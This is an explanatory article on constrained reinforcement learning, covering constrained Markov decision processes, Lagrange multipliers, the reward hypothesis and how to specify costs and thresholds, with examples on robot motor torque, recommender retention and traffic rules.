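# Constrained reinforcement learning for motor wear, long-term engagement and traffic rules

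## Rewards, costs and the constrained decision problem

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping one or more other quantities within set limits. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers have to combine everything they care about into a single reward, including things they would more naturally state as limits, such as how hard a robot may drive its motors or how many users a recommender may lose. The constrained version keeps these limits separate from the reward. Its mathematical form, the constrained Markov decision process, is a small extension of the ordinary Markov decision process, which this section describes first.

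### A walking robot and its reward

In *Humanoid*, a test problem in the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium library of simulated tasks, a two-legged figure in a physics simulator must walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. The *agent* is the program that controls the figure. Every 0.015 seconds it receives the *state*, here 348 numbers that describe the positions and velocities of the body parts, their masses and the forces on them. It responds with an *action*, which consists of 17 torques (turning forces), one per joint, each between −0.4 and 0.4. The simulator then computes the next state.

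A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The rule may be random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of picking action a in state s. For robots like this one, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, plus chance, the problem is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

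After each step the agent also receives a *reward*, a single number. Training aims at the sum of these numbers over time, the *return*. A lunge that ends in a fall earns a little speed now and forfeits everything the robot would have earned afterwards, so it is a poor action even though its immediate reward is high. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, shrinks each reward once for every step that the agent has to wait for it:

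$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots, including a humanoid, with γ = 0.99. This gives a reward 100 steps ahead, or a second and a half for the Farama humanoid, about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one. A reward 1,000 steps ahead, the full length of an episode, has almost no weight. The same policy can earn different returns on different runs by chance, so the aim is to maximise the *expected* return, $J_R(\pi)$, which is the average over all the runs the policy could produce.

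None of this settles what the reward should contain. Farama's designers add up four terms at every step:

$$r = 5 \;+\; 1.25 \times \text{forward speed} \;-\; 0.1 \times \text{squared torques} \;-\; 0.0000005 \times \text{squared contact forces}$$

The 5 is a bonus for staying upright, which the robot gets as long as its torso is between 1 and 2 metres high. The torque term penalises large efforts, as a stand-in for energy use, and the contact term penalises hard impacts. The weights in front set how much each term counts relative to the others. With all 17 joints at full torque, the torque penalty is 0.27 per step, which equals the reward for an extra 0.22 metres per second of speed and is about a twentieth of the bonus for staying upright. Someone chose the torque weight of 0.1 by hand, and nothing in the simulator can show whether it is a sensible penalty for strain on the motors.

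The library's maintainers chose the defaults, and users can change them. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises users who load their own robot to set the torque weight "according to the needs of the robot", starting at 0 and raising it as needed. The sample code for a four-legged robot uses 0.001. In practice, the user trains a policy, watches what it does, changes the weight and trains again. Tessler and colleagues describe this search as slow and computationally intensive, and in their experiments a weight that produced acceptable behaviour on one robot could ruin it on another.

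Farama Foundation also publishes *MO-Humanoid*, a version of the task that returns forward speed and torque cost as two separate numbers. Users can recover the standard task by combining them with the weights 1.25 and 0.1. Any other pair of weights would define a different problem, in general with a different best policy. No pair of weights specifies a limit, so an engineer who knows how much torque the motors can stand can't directly convert that knowledge into a weight.

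### The constrained problem

In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) the engineer enters the limit itself. Each step yields, besides the reward, a second number: the *cost* c(s, a), for instance the amount of torque that the robot has just applied. Costs accumulate over time into an expected cost $J_C(\pi)$, much as rewards accumulate into $J_R(\pi)$. The designer sets a *threshold* α, and the problem becomes

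$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \alpha .$$

A policy with $J_C(\pi) \le \alpha$ is *feasible*. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. If there are several costs, each has its own threshold, and a feasible policy meets all of them. Some requirements are lower bounds, such as keeping at least a certain number of users, but a change of sign turns them into upper bounds of the same form. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* writes every constraint as a lower bound on a second reward.

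A CMDP may have no solution, unlike a finite MDP without constraints, which always has one. For example, there may be no policy that satisfies both a very low torque limit and a high minimum speed. Checking whether a feasible policy exists therefore comes before looking for the best one.

*Human-Centric Active Perception for Autonomous Observation* (2020) specifies the same scenarios with weights and with thresholds, so the two methods can be compared directly. From one scenario to another, the designers lower the limit on one cost from 180 to 20 and keep the other thresholds the same. To do the same with weights, they had to change three numbers: the reward's weight fell from 0.67 to 0.35, that cost's weight rose from 0 to 0.22, and the weight on a cost whose limit had not changed rose from 0.33 to 0.43. The threshold also has a meaning outside the formula because it is in the same units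 as the cost.

The constraint $J_C(\pi) \le \alpha$ limits only the expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed α. If the threshold for average torque is 25 percent, a policy that runs at 20 percent in nine episodes out of ten and at 60 percent in the tenth is feasible, because its average is 24 percent. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the threshold a "budget", which fits because a policy may incur cost up to α on average, wherever doing so earns the most reward. A limit on the average rules out every violation only when the cost is never negative and α is zero. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, consider constraints on the expectation typically insufficient for most engineering systems. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*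 (2026) uses a stricter form, which limits the cost still to come after every history that the policy can reach, not just the cost expected at the start.

### A penalty weight that nobody chooses

Ordinary training methods maximise one quantity and have no place for a side condition. The common remedy is to fold the constraint into the objective by means of the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda \,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - \alpha\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

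The term in brackets is the amount by which the policy overshoots the threshold. The number λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the penalty per unit of overshoot. For a fixed λ, the best policy is the one that maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$, because λα is the same for every policy. When costs add up over time in the same way as rewards, this is an ordinary MDP whose reward at each step is r − λc. So far, the penalty λc is no different from the energy term in the humanoid's reward.

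The difference is that the designer supplies only α, and λ is chosen to make L as small as possible for each policy. If the policy is feasible, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the plain return. If the policy is infeasible, the bracket is positive, and L falls without limit as λ grows. A policy that maximises this smallest value of L is therefore the best feasible policy.

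In an example with invented numbers, a robot has three gaits and a torque threshold of 25 percent, and λ is the penalty per percentage point.

| Gait | Expected return | Average torque | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 2 | L at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40 | 15% | 50 | 60 | **80** |
| Brisk | 70 | 24% | 71 | **72** | 74 |
| Sprint | 90 | 35% | **80** | 70 | 50 |

At λ = 1 the penalty is too weak, and the robot sprints even though this exceeds the limit. At λ = 4 the penalty is so strong that the robot crawls, staying well within the limit but getting little return. Any λ between roughly 1.8 and 3.3 selects the brisk gait, which has the highest return of the three gaits within the limit. Doubling every reward leaves the limit unchanged, because the scale of the reward does not affect how fast the motors wear, but λ = 2 now selects the sprint. A designer using a fixed penalty weight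 would have to notice this and retune λ, whereas a method that searches for λ would raise it automatically.

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, showed why such a search can work when the limit is on average cost per step and the set of states is finite. As λ rises, the cost of the best policy for that λ never increases. If at least one policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit, there is a finite critical λ beyond which the constraint holds. Algorithms for neural networks similarly raise λ while the policy's cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below, but with fewer guarantees.

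One can think of the final λ as an exchange rate between cost and reward, but optimizing a single reward with the right exchange rate is not quite equivalent to solving the constrained problem. In the example, a robot that sprints in one episode out of eleven and walks briskly in the rest has an average torque of exactly 25 percent and a slightly higher return than the brisk gait alone, but no fixed λ makes that mixture the only optimal policy.

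### Three problems in this form

A simulated walking robot earns its reward mainly by moving forward. Its cost is the average torque it applies to its motors, used as a proxy for wear. Tessler and colleagues set the threshold at 25 percent.

A recommender system picks the next item or advertisement for each user. Its reward is revenue, and its cost is the share of users who do not come back the next day. The threshold is the largest share that the company will accept, which in effect sets a minimum level of long-term engagement.

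An automated car earns reward for progress towards its destination, and the cost measures by how much or for how long it breaks a traffic rule, such as the time it spends above the speed limit. The threshold on this cost is zero or very close to it, because traffic law does not permit any violations.

### Where the CMDP comes from

The CMDP comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run systems such as queues, networks and factories. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear conditions on how often each action occurs in each state, removing a restriction from earlier solutions. Beutler and Ross were motivated by computer and communication systems, where an operator might want an absolute limit on how often the system crashes. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*,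 gave a unified treatment of CMDPs with a single controller, which might, for example, have to keep delays and losses low while increasing throughput. Later papers routinely cite the book for the definition of a CMDP.

Most of this theory assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities, and the simplest versions need a finite list of states. Neither assumption helps much with a humanoid whose state is 348 real numbers. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks on sampled experience, began working seriously on CMDPs around 2017 and 2018. Tessler and colleagues include Achiam and colleagues' *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) and a method by Dalal and colleagues (2018) among the approaches that preceded their own. Work on recommender systems followed soon after. *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback* (2020)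 formulates recommendation as a CMDP with a reward, a cost and a threshold between 0 and 1. In 2025, Bloor and colleagues introduced constrained reinforcement learning to chemical engineers as a specialised subfield with its own methods.

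## Whether a single reward could do the same job

Penalising torque with the right weight nearly solved the robot's constrained problem. Whether a better reward could solve it fully bears on the *reward hypothesis*, a well-known claim about reinforcement learning. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) attributes the hypothesis to Richard Sutton. In 2004 he proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. If he is right, a torque limit can be expressed as a reward.

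The hypothesis raises a mathematical question and a practical one, which are easy to confuse. The mathematical question is whether there is a reward whose maximisation is equivalent to pursuing the goal. The practical question is whether a designer can find that reward without first solving the problem some other way. For constrained problems, such a reward usually does not exist, though this depends on what counts as equivalent. Even when one exists, it is still difficult for a designer to find.

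### An example in which no weight works

The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári gives a counterexample in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. An agent in the left state can stay or move right, and an agent in the right state can only stay. Moving right has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Staying on the left has a reward and cost of 0. Staying on the right has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which can offset the cost of moving right. The expected cost must not exceed 0. (Szepesvári writes the cost as a second reward with the opposite sign, which is equivalent.) For simplicity, the discount factor here is 0, so only the first step counts, and the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8.

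Write p for the probability that the agent, when it is on the left, stays there. Then

$$J_R = 0.8\,(1-p) + 0.2, \qquad J_C = 0.8\,(1-p) - 0.2 .$$

The limit $J_C \le 0$ requires p to be at least 0.75. Since the reward falls as p rises, the best feasible policy has p = 0.75 and earns 0.4. A *deterministic* policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, must either always move or never move. Always moving earns 1 but breaks the limit with an expected cost of 0.6, so the best feasible deterministic policy is never to move, which earns 0.2, half as much as the random policy.

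Merging the two signals as in the Lagrangian gives a single reward, r − λc. On the left, this reward is 1 − λ for moving and 0 for staying.

| Policy on the left | Expected reward | Expected cost | Merged reward, λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.0 | 0.6 | **0.7** | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Stay with probability 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always stay | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | **0.6** |

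The agent always moves if λ is below 1, which breaks the constraint, and never moves if λ is above 1, which gives up half the reward it could have had. If λ is 1, both actions score the same, so every policy scores 0.4, including the one that breaks the limit by the most.

The weight of 1 is still correct. It is the λ at which the best merged score is lowest, and that score, 0.4, equals the return of the best feasible policy. Knowing this weight doesn't help find the right policy, which is only one of infinitely many that are optimal under it. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with equal probability, Alice breaks even whatever she does, so she can't work out her own strategy from his. She should still pick at random, because Bob could adjust to exploit anything else. In the same way, p = 0.75 is the only policy against which no change of λ would lower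 the score. If the agent moved more often, a higher λ would lower it, and if it moved less often, a lower λ would.

A different reward would not help either. Suppose the reward is x for staying on the left, y for moving and z for being on the right, where x, y and z can be any numbers. The expected reward is then 0.8(px + (1−p)y) + 0.2z, which is a straight line in p. Between p = 0 and p = 1, it is either flat or highest at one of the ends, so it can't have its only peak at p = 0.75.

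The same thing happens in larger problems. For a finite set of states and actions, one can describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each pair of state and action:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a), \qquad (1-\gamma)\,J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a) .$$

For any reward, the return is a weighted sum of these shares. The achievable occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and the deterministic policies are at its corners. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum at some corner, so an ordinary MDP has an optimal deterministic policy. A constraint cuts off part of the solid. The best remaining point often lies on the cut, partway along one of the old edges, and a policy there has to randomise.

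### Random policies and where they start

The two-state example shows some of the differences between CMDPs and ordinary MDPs that Szepesvári lists, mostly from Altman's book. An optimal policy for a CMDP may have to randomise, and it may depend on where the agent starts. If the probability of starting on the left is β, the best p is (2β − 1)/β whenever β is above one half. This is a third for β = 0.6, three quarters for β = 0.8 and eight ninths for β = 0.9. Starts on the right offset moves from the left, so the constraint allows fewer moves as those starts become rarer. An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal for every starting distribution, but a constrained recommender could need a new policy just because the mix of new and returning users had shifted, even if each kind of user behaved as before.

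An optimal policy for a CMDP can choose actions from the current state alone, as long as it may randomise. With n constraints, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. A robot with a finite set of states and a single torque limit would therefore need to randomise in at most one of them.

The return lost by ruling out random policies varies a great deal. In the two-state example, it can be nearly the whole difference between the best and the worst policy. With β = 0.51, the best feasible policy earns 0.98 and the best deterministic one earns 0.49, which is also the least that any policy can earn. In the earlier example with three gaits, mixing the sprint with the brisk gait raises the return only from 70 to about 71.8, and an engineer might well give up that gain for a robot that always walks the same way.

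Randomness also makes it hard to explain or defend a particular decision, such as what a website showed a customer or when an automated car braked. But requiring a deterministic policy can make the problem much harder. Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it quickly for all large problems.

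His proof turns an old puzzle into a CMDP. The puzzle is whether some round trip through N towns joined by one-way roads visits each town exactly once. The towns are the states, the roads are the actions, and the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it leaves its home town. A deterministic policy that comes home every N steps has a return of exactly 1/(1 − γ^N). If two constraints require the return to be at least and at most this number, the only deterministic policies that satisfy both are those that make the full round trip, so finding one solves the puzzle. If policies may randomise, finding a feasible one is a linear program, for which fast methods exist. With a single constraint, a feasible policy can be found by maximising the constrained quantity alone and checking whether the result reaches the threshold.

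### What it means for a reward to express a goal

A defender of the hypothesis could object that the two-state example sets too strict a standard. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, distinguish two senses in which a reward can express a goal. In the weaker sense, a reward expresses a goal if the desired policy is optimal under it. Such a reward exists for every deterministic policy without memory, because the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do, and 0 otherwise. But the designer must already have the policy to write this reward.

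In the stronger sense, the reward must rank all policies in the right order. Skalse and Abate prefer this sense because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy. If a reward ranks the best policy correctly but misorders the others, training may settle on a policy that the designer would rank low. In the two-state example with λ = 2, the merged reward gives the top rank to always staying, which is feasible, but it also ranks p = 0.9 above p = 0.8, although both are feasible and p = 0.8 earns more.

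They prove a general theorem for the stronger sense. Suppose a designer has several rewards and a rule for ranking policies by their expected returns on each. If any single reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The single reward must be *Markovian*, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, and the rest of the problem must stay the same. The theorem resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result that, under mild conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

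No single reward can therefore express a rule that is not equivalent to a weighted sum, and a threshold is such a rule. Skalse and Abate consider a ranking in which policies below the required level are ordered by how close they come to it, and policies that reach it are ordered by the other return. No Markovian reward reproduces this ranking except in degenerate cases where no policy gets past the threshold, every policy meets it, or the two rewards rank all policies identically.

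The theorem does not show that a single reward always leads to bad behaviour. A designer who only wants a feasible policy with a return within a few percent of the best can often get it from a weighted sum. The authors list as an open problem how much a designer loses, at worst, by approximating such a goal with one reward.

Some goals other than constraints are also hard to express as a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) considers goals stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of the paths an agent might take, and shows that each kind includes goals no Markovian reward can express. In one example, there are two states with the same two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state, but it can take either action in either state. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions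 equally good in each state, so taking the same action in both states is also optimal. A cost budget links states in a similar way, because whether the agent can take a high-cost action in one state without exceeding the budget depends on what it does in the others.

Shuwa Miura (2023) calls a policy acceptable if its return on each of several rewards is above a lower bound, which is the same as being feasible in a CMDP. Bowling and colleagues cite Miura's result that several rewards with such bounds can express strictly more than one reward can. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that multiple bounded rewards still can't express every set of acceptable policies.

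### Where constraints fall among 17 ways to state a goal

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and worked out, for each pair, whether one can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The ordinary discounted reward comes out as one of the weakest: 14 of the other 16 can express everything it can. None of the 17 is called constrained reinforcement learning, but it isn't hard to see where it belongs. The ranking depends only on two expected values, $J_R$ and $J_C$, and a single formula can produce it:

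$$U(\pi) = \begin{cases} e^{J_R(\pi)} & \text{if } J_C(\pi) \le \alpha, \\[2pt] \alpha - J_C(\pi) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every feasible policy scores above zero, with higher returns giving higher scores. If a policy is infeasible, its score is below zero and falls the further it overshoots. Subramani and colleagues call this type of objective *outer* multi-objective reinforcement learning because it applies the formula outside the average, after each return has been averaged over all runs. The *inner* version applies the formula to the returns of each run and then averages the results.

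The order matters a great deal for thresholds. Suppose the goal is for something to happen in at least half of all runs, with no preference beyond that. A designer who scores each run separately must give higher scores to runs where it happens, and the agent will then try to make it happen in all of them. No way of scoring individual runs can express indifference above one half. The limit on average torque is the same kind of goal, since no single run can satisfy or break it.

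The jump in the formula at $J_C = \alpha$ is another obstacle, because a tiny change to a policy changes its score only slightly under an ordinary discounted reward. No continuous score can produce the ranking in the two-state example, where p = 0.75 is the best policy but p = 0.7499 is infeasible and ranks below even p = 1.

More expressive formalisms can be harder to use. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive ones in general. Some of the equivalences they show between formalisms also need a separate reward for every possible transition. A constrained problem uses little of this expressive power, typically one reward and a few costs. If the problem is finite, it remains a linear program.

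### Conditions under which the hypothesis holds

Bowling and colleagues do not try to prove or refute the hypothesis for all goals. They ask instead which goals it is true of. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Four of their conditions, or axioms, come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

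- *Completeness*: of any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, this remains true after mixing both with the same third option in the same proportion.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

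They add a fifth axiom for decisions over time, *temporal γ-indifference*. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories can change the difference in their values only by shrinking it by a factor that depends on the step. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markovian reward represents them, with a discount factor that can vary from step to step.

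Constrained objectives violate the independence axiom. In Bowling and colleagues' example, reduced to its payoffs, a high-cost run has reward 1 and cost 1, a low-cost run has reward 0 and cost −1, and the average cost may not exceed 0. Option A is an even mixture of the two runs, so it has reward 0.5 and cost 0, which is just feasible. Option B is the high-cost run every time, which is infeasible, so A is better. If each option is then mixed half and half with the low-cost run, A has reward 0.25 and cost −0.5, while B has reward 0.5 and cost 0, so B is now feasible and better. The preference reverses even though both options were mixed with the same run, because the low-cost runs bring B's average cost down to the limit.

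The paper's example for continuity mistakenly treats a history as infeasible when its own table shows it is feasible. The conclusion is still correct, as a different choice of options shows. Let A again be the even mixture, exactly at the limit. Let B be the thrifty run and C a run with no reward and a cost of 1. B ranks between A and C, but no mixture of A and C ranks equal to B, as continuity would require, because pure A ranks above B and any mixture with even a little of C exceeds the limit and ranks below B.

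So either constrained objectives are an exception to the hypothesis, or they are not goals that a rational designer should have. Subramani and colleagues raise the same issue about the objectives they compare. A defender of the axioms can say that thresholds are shorthand. An average torque of 25.1 percent is only slightly worse for a motor than 24.9. The owner cares about wear, which has some price per unit, and once that price is known a single reward is enough. This is quite plausible for motors, but less convincing when somebody else has set the limit. If a regulator caps a factory's average emissions, the operator has good reason to treat emissions just below the cap very differently from emissions just above it, and to use any slack from quiet weeks in busy ones, which is the pattern that violates the independence axiom.

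In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues (2021) argued that maximising a single reward is sufficient to produce most of the behaviour we see in natural and artificial intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that multi-objective rewards are necessary, in particular for developing and aligning artificial general intelligence. Bowling and colleagues separate this question from Sutton's earlier claim, since a theory of where abilities come from need not explain how to state goals. Even if an agent can learn to walk by maximising one reward, its designer might still need a threshold to specify how much torque is too much.

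### Adding memory, or changing the reward

One way to keep a single reward is to give the agent a richer state. Suppose the agent should act differently in each of two states. This is easy to express if the state also records what the agent did last time, because the designer can then reward the opposite action. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with risk. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. A designer who dislikes variation strongly enough wants the agent to choose whichever it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. A policy without memory can do this only if the state includes the first reward.

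Memory also works for a budget that applies to each run. If the state includes the cost so far, the reward can heavily penalize the step that takes the total over the limit. Memory doesn't work for a limit on the expected cost. Even a reward that depends on everything that has happened in a run scores only that run, so it can't express a threshold on an average over runs.

The other way is to let the reward change during training. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies goals of minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the occupancy measure. These include constrained problems, imitating an expert, and exploring all states and actions as evenly as possible. The paper shows that for some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. As in the two-state example, every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but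 a goal like even exploration may not have one.

The proposed method is a game between two players. In each round, one player sets a reward based on what the agent has done so far, and the other uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy for that reward. If both players use suitable algorithms, the average of the occupancy measures converges to the solution. With typical algorithms, the error after K rounds is at most proportional to 1/√K, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. The analysis assumes that the rewards stay within fixed bounds, which for a constrained problem means capping λ.

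In the two-state example, λ would hover around 1. Whenever it fell below 1 the agent would always move, and whenever it rose above 1 the agent would always stay. If the agent moved in a quarter of the rounds and stayed in the rest, the average would be the correct policy, with reward 0.4 and cost 0, even though no individual round produced it. The last policy of such a run may therefore be a bad one. To get a usable policy, one averages the occupancy measures and sets the probability of each action to its share of the time spent in that state:

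$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\bar d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \bar d(s,a')} .$$

Despite the paper's title, this result does little to support the reward hypothesis in its original form, because each round has its own reward and none of these rewards describes the goal. The designer still states the goal as a threshold, and the rewards follow from it. The result is still encouraging in practice, because algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning remain useful as components. Szepesvári reaches a similar conclusion and takes it as a reason to keep improving methods for a single reward.

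### Finding the weight in practice

Many designers would accept a deterministic policy and a slightly lower return. A fixed weight that gives them acceptable behaviour may well exist, but they would still need a way to find it.

A weight sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of cost. The units of cost are usually clear enough, but the units of reward often aren't. For the simulated humanoid, reward is measured in points of a sum that Farama's designers made up, and motor manufacturers don't publish how many of those points to subtract for torque.

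The correct weight also depends on parts of the problem unrelated to the limit. In the two-state example, raising the reward for moving right from 1 to 3 raises the critical weight from 1 to 3 but changes neither the limit nor the best policy. Raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.25 doubles the critical weight, because an agent that moves now also counts the credits it will collect later. Raising the chance of starting on the left from 0.8 to 0.9 leaves the weight at 1 but raises the best probability of staying from 0.75 to 0.89. A weight carefully tuned on one task is therefore a poor guide to the right weight for the next, as the torque weights of Tessler and colleagues showed.

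A designer rarely knows the correct weight at the start, because it comes from solving the constrained problem. Finding the weight for a given limit takes repeated rounds of training, and the search may have to start over if the reward or the environment changes.

A single reward is enough when the designer knows in advance how much weight to give each quantity. If a warehouse robot earns a fixed fee per parcel and its owner pays a fixed price for electricity, the right reward is the fees minus the electricity bill. A cap on electricity would make things worse, because it would stop the robot from working on days when the extra parcels would earn more than the power costs. A constraint makes sense when the designer knows the limit but not how much weight the limited quantity should have in the reward. This is usually the case with a motor's rated load, a minimum share of returning users or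 a speed limit.

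## Writing a goal as a cost and a threshold

A designer who knows the limit still has to put it in a form that a training algorithm can use. The usual order of work is:

1. Name the quantity to limit, such as motor load or red lights run.
2. Find a signal that measures it at every step.
3. Choose whether the limit applies to a sum, an average, a probability or every single step.
4. Set the threshold in units that people already use for that quantity.
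5. Decide what the system should do if it cannot meet the threshold.

If one of the first three steps goes wrong, a policy can satisfy the constraint as written and still do what the designer wanted to prevent.

### Measuring the quantity

Torque is easy to measure because the simulator reports it at every step, but other quantities are harder. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint *explicit* if a formula can check it, and *implicit* if the system is too complex for an accurate formula and designers have to train a model to check whether an action complies. Next-day retention is closer to implicit. Nobody knows at the time of a click whether the user will come back, so a limit on retention is only as reliable as the model used to predict it.

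The cost can be an amount or a yes-or-no flag. Suppose a designer measures speeding in kilometres per hour above the limit and allows an average of 1. A car that is always 1 km/h too fast complies, and so does a car that drives 50 km/h too fast for 2 percent of the time. If the cost is 1 when the car is speeding and 0 otherwise, its average is the share of time spent speeding. This is easy to interpret, but driving 1 km/h over the limit now counts the same as driving 50 km/h over. Using two flags would help distinguish them, one for any speeding and one for speeding by more than 20 km/h, with a much lower threshold on the second.

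Flags also don't show how close the agent is to a violation. In some of the navigation tasks in *SB-TRPO* (2025), the cost is 1 only if the agent touches a hazard. The cost is the same whether the agent passes a centimetre away or keeps well clear, so the agent learns nothing from it until it hits something.

### Four forms of limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways of writing a constraint. Four forms cover the main differences. Here $c_t$ is the cost at step t and T is the number of steps.

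| Form | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le \alpha$ | Damage in a process that may end at any moment |
| Mean value | $\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t c_t\right] \le \alpha$ | Average motor load over a shift |
| Probability of an event | $P(\text{event at any step}) \le \delta$ | A collision during a trip |
| Per-step (peak) limit | $c_t \le \alpha$ at every t | The most torque a joint can take |

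The discounted sum is popular largely because it has the same structure as the return, so it is easy to combine with the reward using a multiplier.

Limits on sums and averages suit quantities where using less now leaves room to use more later. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give fuel and total exposure as examples. They argue that joint torque, muscle use and the force of the feet on the ground often don't work this way. For example, a knee that has carried little load for a minute can't take twice its rated load in the next.

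For such limits, they propose calculating reward as if each violation lowered the probability that the run survives, with only surviving runs earning reward. If every violation multiplies this probability by 0.9, ten violations leave the agent with 35 percent of the reward it would otherwise earn from then on. With this method, a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles reached its most natural gait after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for a specialised method that did about equally well. The method doesn't cap total cost in general or guarantee that any particular action is safe.

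Some sums have to stay within the limit on every run. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station on the energy in its battery. If the limit applied only to expected energy use, the car could meet it and still get stranded on some trips, as long as it used very little energy on others. Wachi and colleagues list a separate form for this case, which requires the sum to stay within the threshold with probability 1. They also allow per-step thresholds to vary, as speed limits do along a route.

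### How discounting distorts a limit

Suppose the cost is a robot arm's torque as a share of its maximum, and the engineer wants an average of at most 0.25. If the cost is the same at every step, the discounted sum with γ = 0.99 is

$$0.25\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.25}{1 - 0.99} = 25 .$$

A limit of 25 percent becomes a limit of 25 on the discounted sum of costs when γ = 0.99, and 250 when γ = 0.999. Engineers don't normally set limits in this form.

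The two limits agree only if the cost is spread evenly over time. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the arm could rest for the first 138 steps and then run its motors at full torque for the remaining 862. Its average torque would be 86 percent, but its discounted sum would be just under 25. An arm that runs at full torque for the first 29 steps and then rests exceeds the discounted limit, even though its average torque is 2.9 percent.

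With a discount factor of 0.99, an event 500 steps ahead has a weight of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 500 steps is 50 seconds. A limit of 0.01 on the discounted number of red lights run would therefore allow the car to run one red light on every trip, as long as it did so at least 50 seconds after the start.

Discounting a cost makes sense if the process could stop at any moment, because a discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1 percent chance of stopping after each step. Most car trips and factory shifts don't end this way, so a mean or an undiscounted sum is usually closer to what the designer meant.

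### Expected counts and probabilities

Even without discounting, a limit of 0.01 expected red-light violations per trip still allows some. A car that runs one red light in every hundred trips meets the limit. A fleet that makes a million trips a day could run 10,000 red lights daily and stay within it.

| Pattern | Expected red lights per trip | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One light in 1 trip out of 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
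| Ten lights in 1 trip out of 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Ten lights in 1 trip out of 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

The probability that something happens at least once is never higher than the expected number of times it happens. As Wachi and colleagues explain, this lets designers replace a limit on the probability, which is hard to handle directly, with the same limit on the expected count. The replacement is safe but may be too strict, since it rules out the last pattern in the table, which has the same probability as the first. For collisions that end the trip, the two limits are the same. For red lights, the count is probably the better choice, because running a ninth or tenth light also endangers people.

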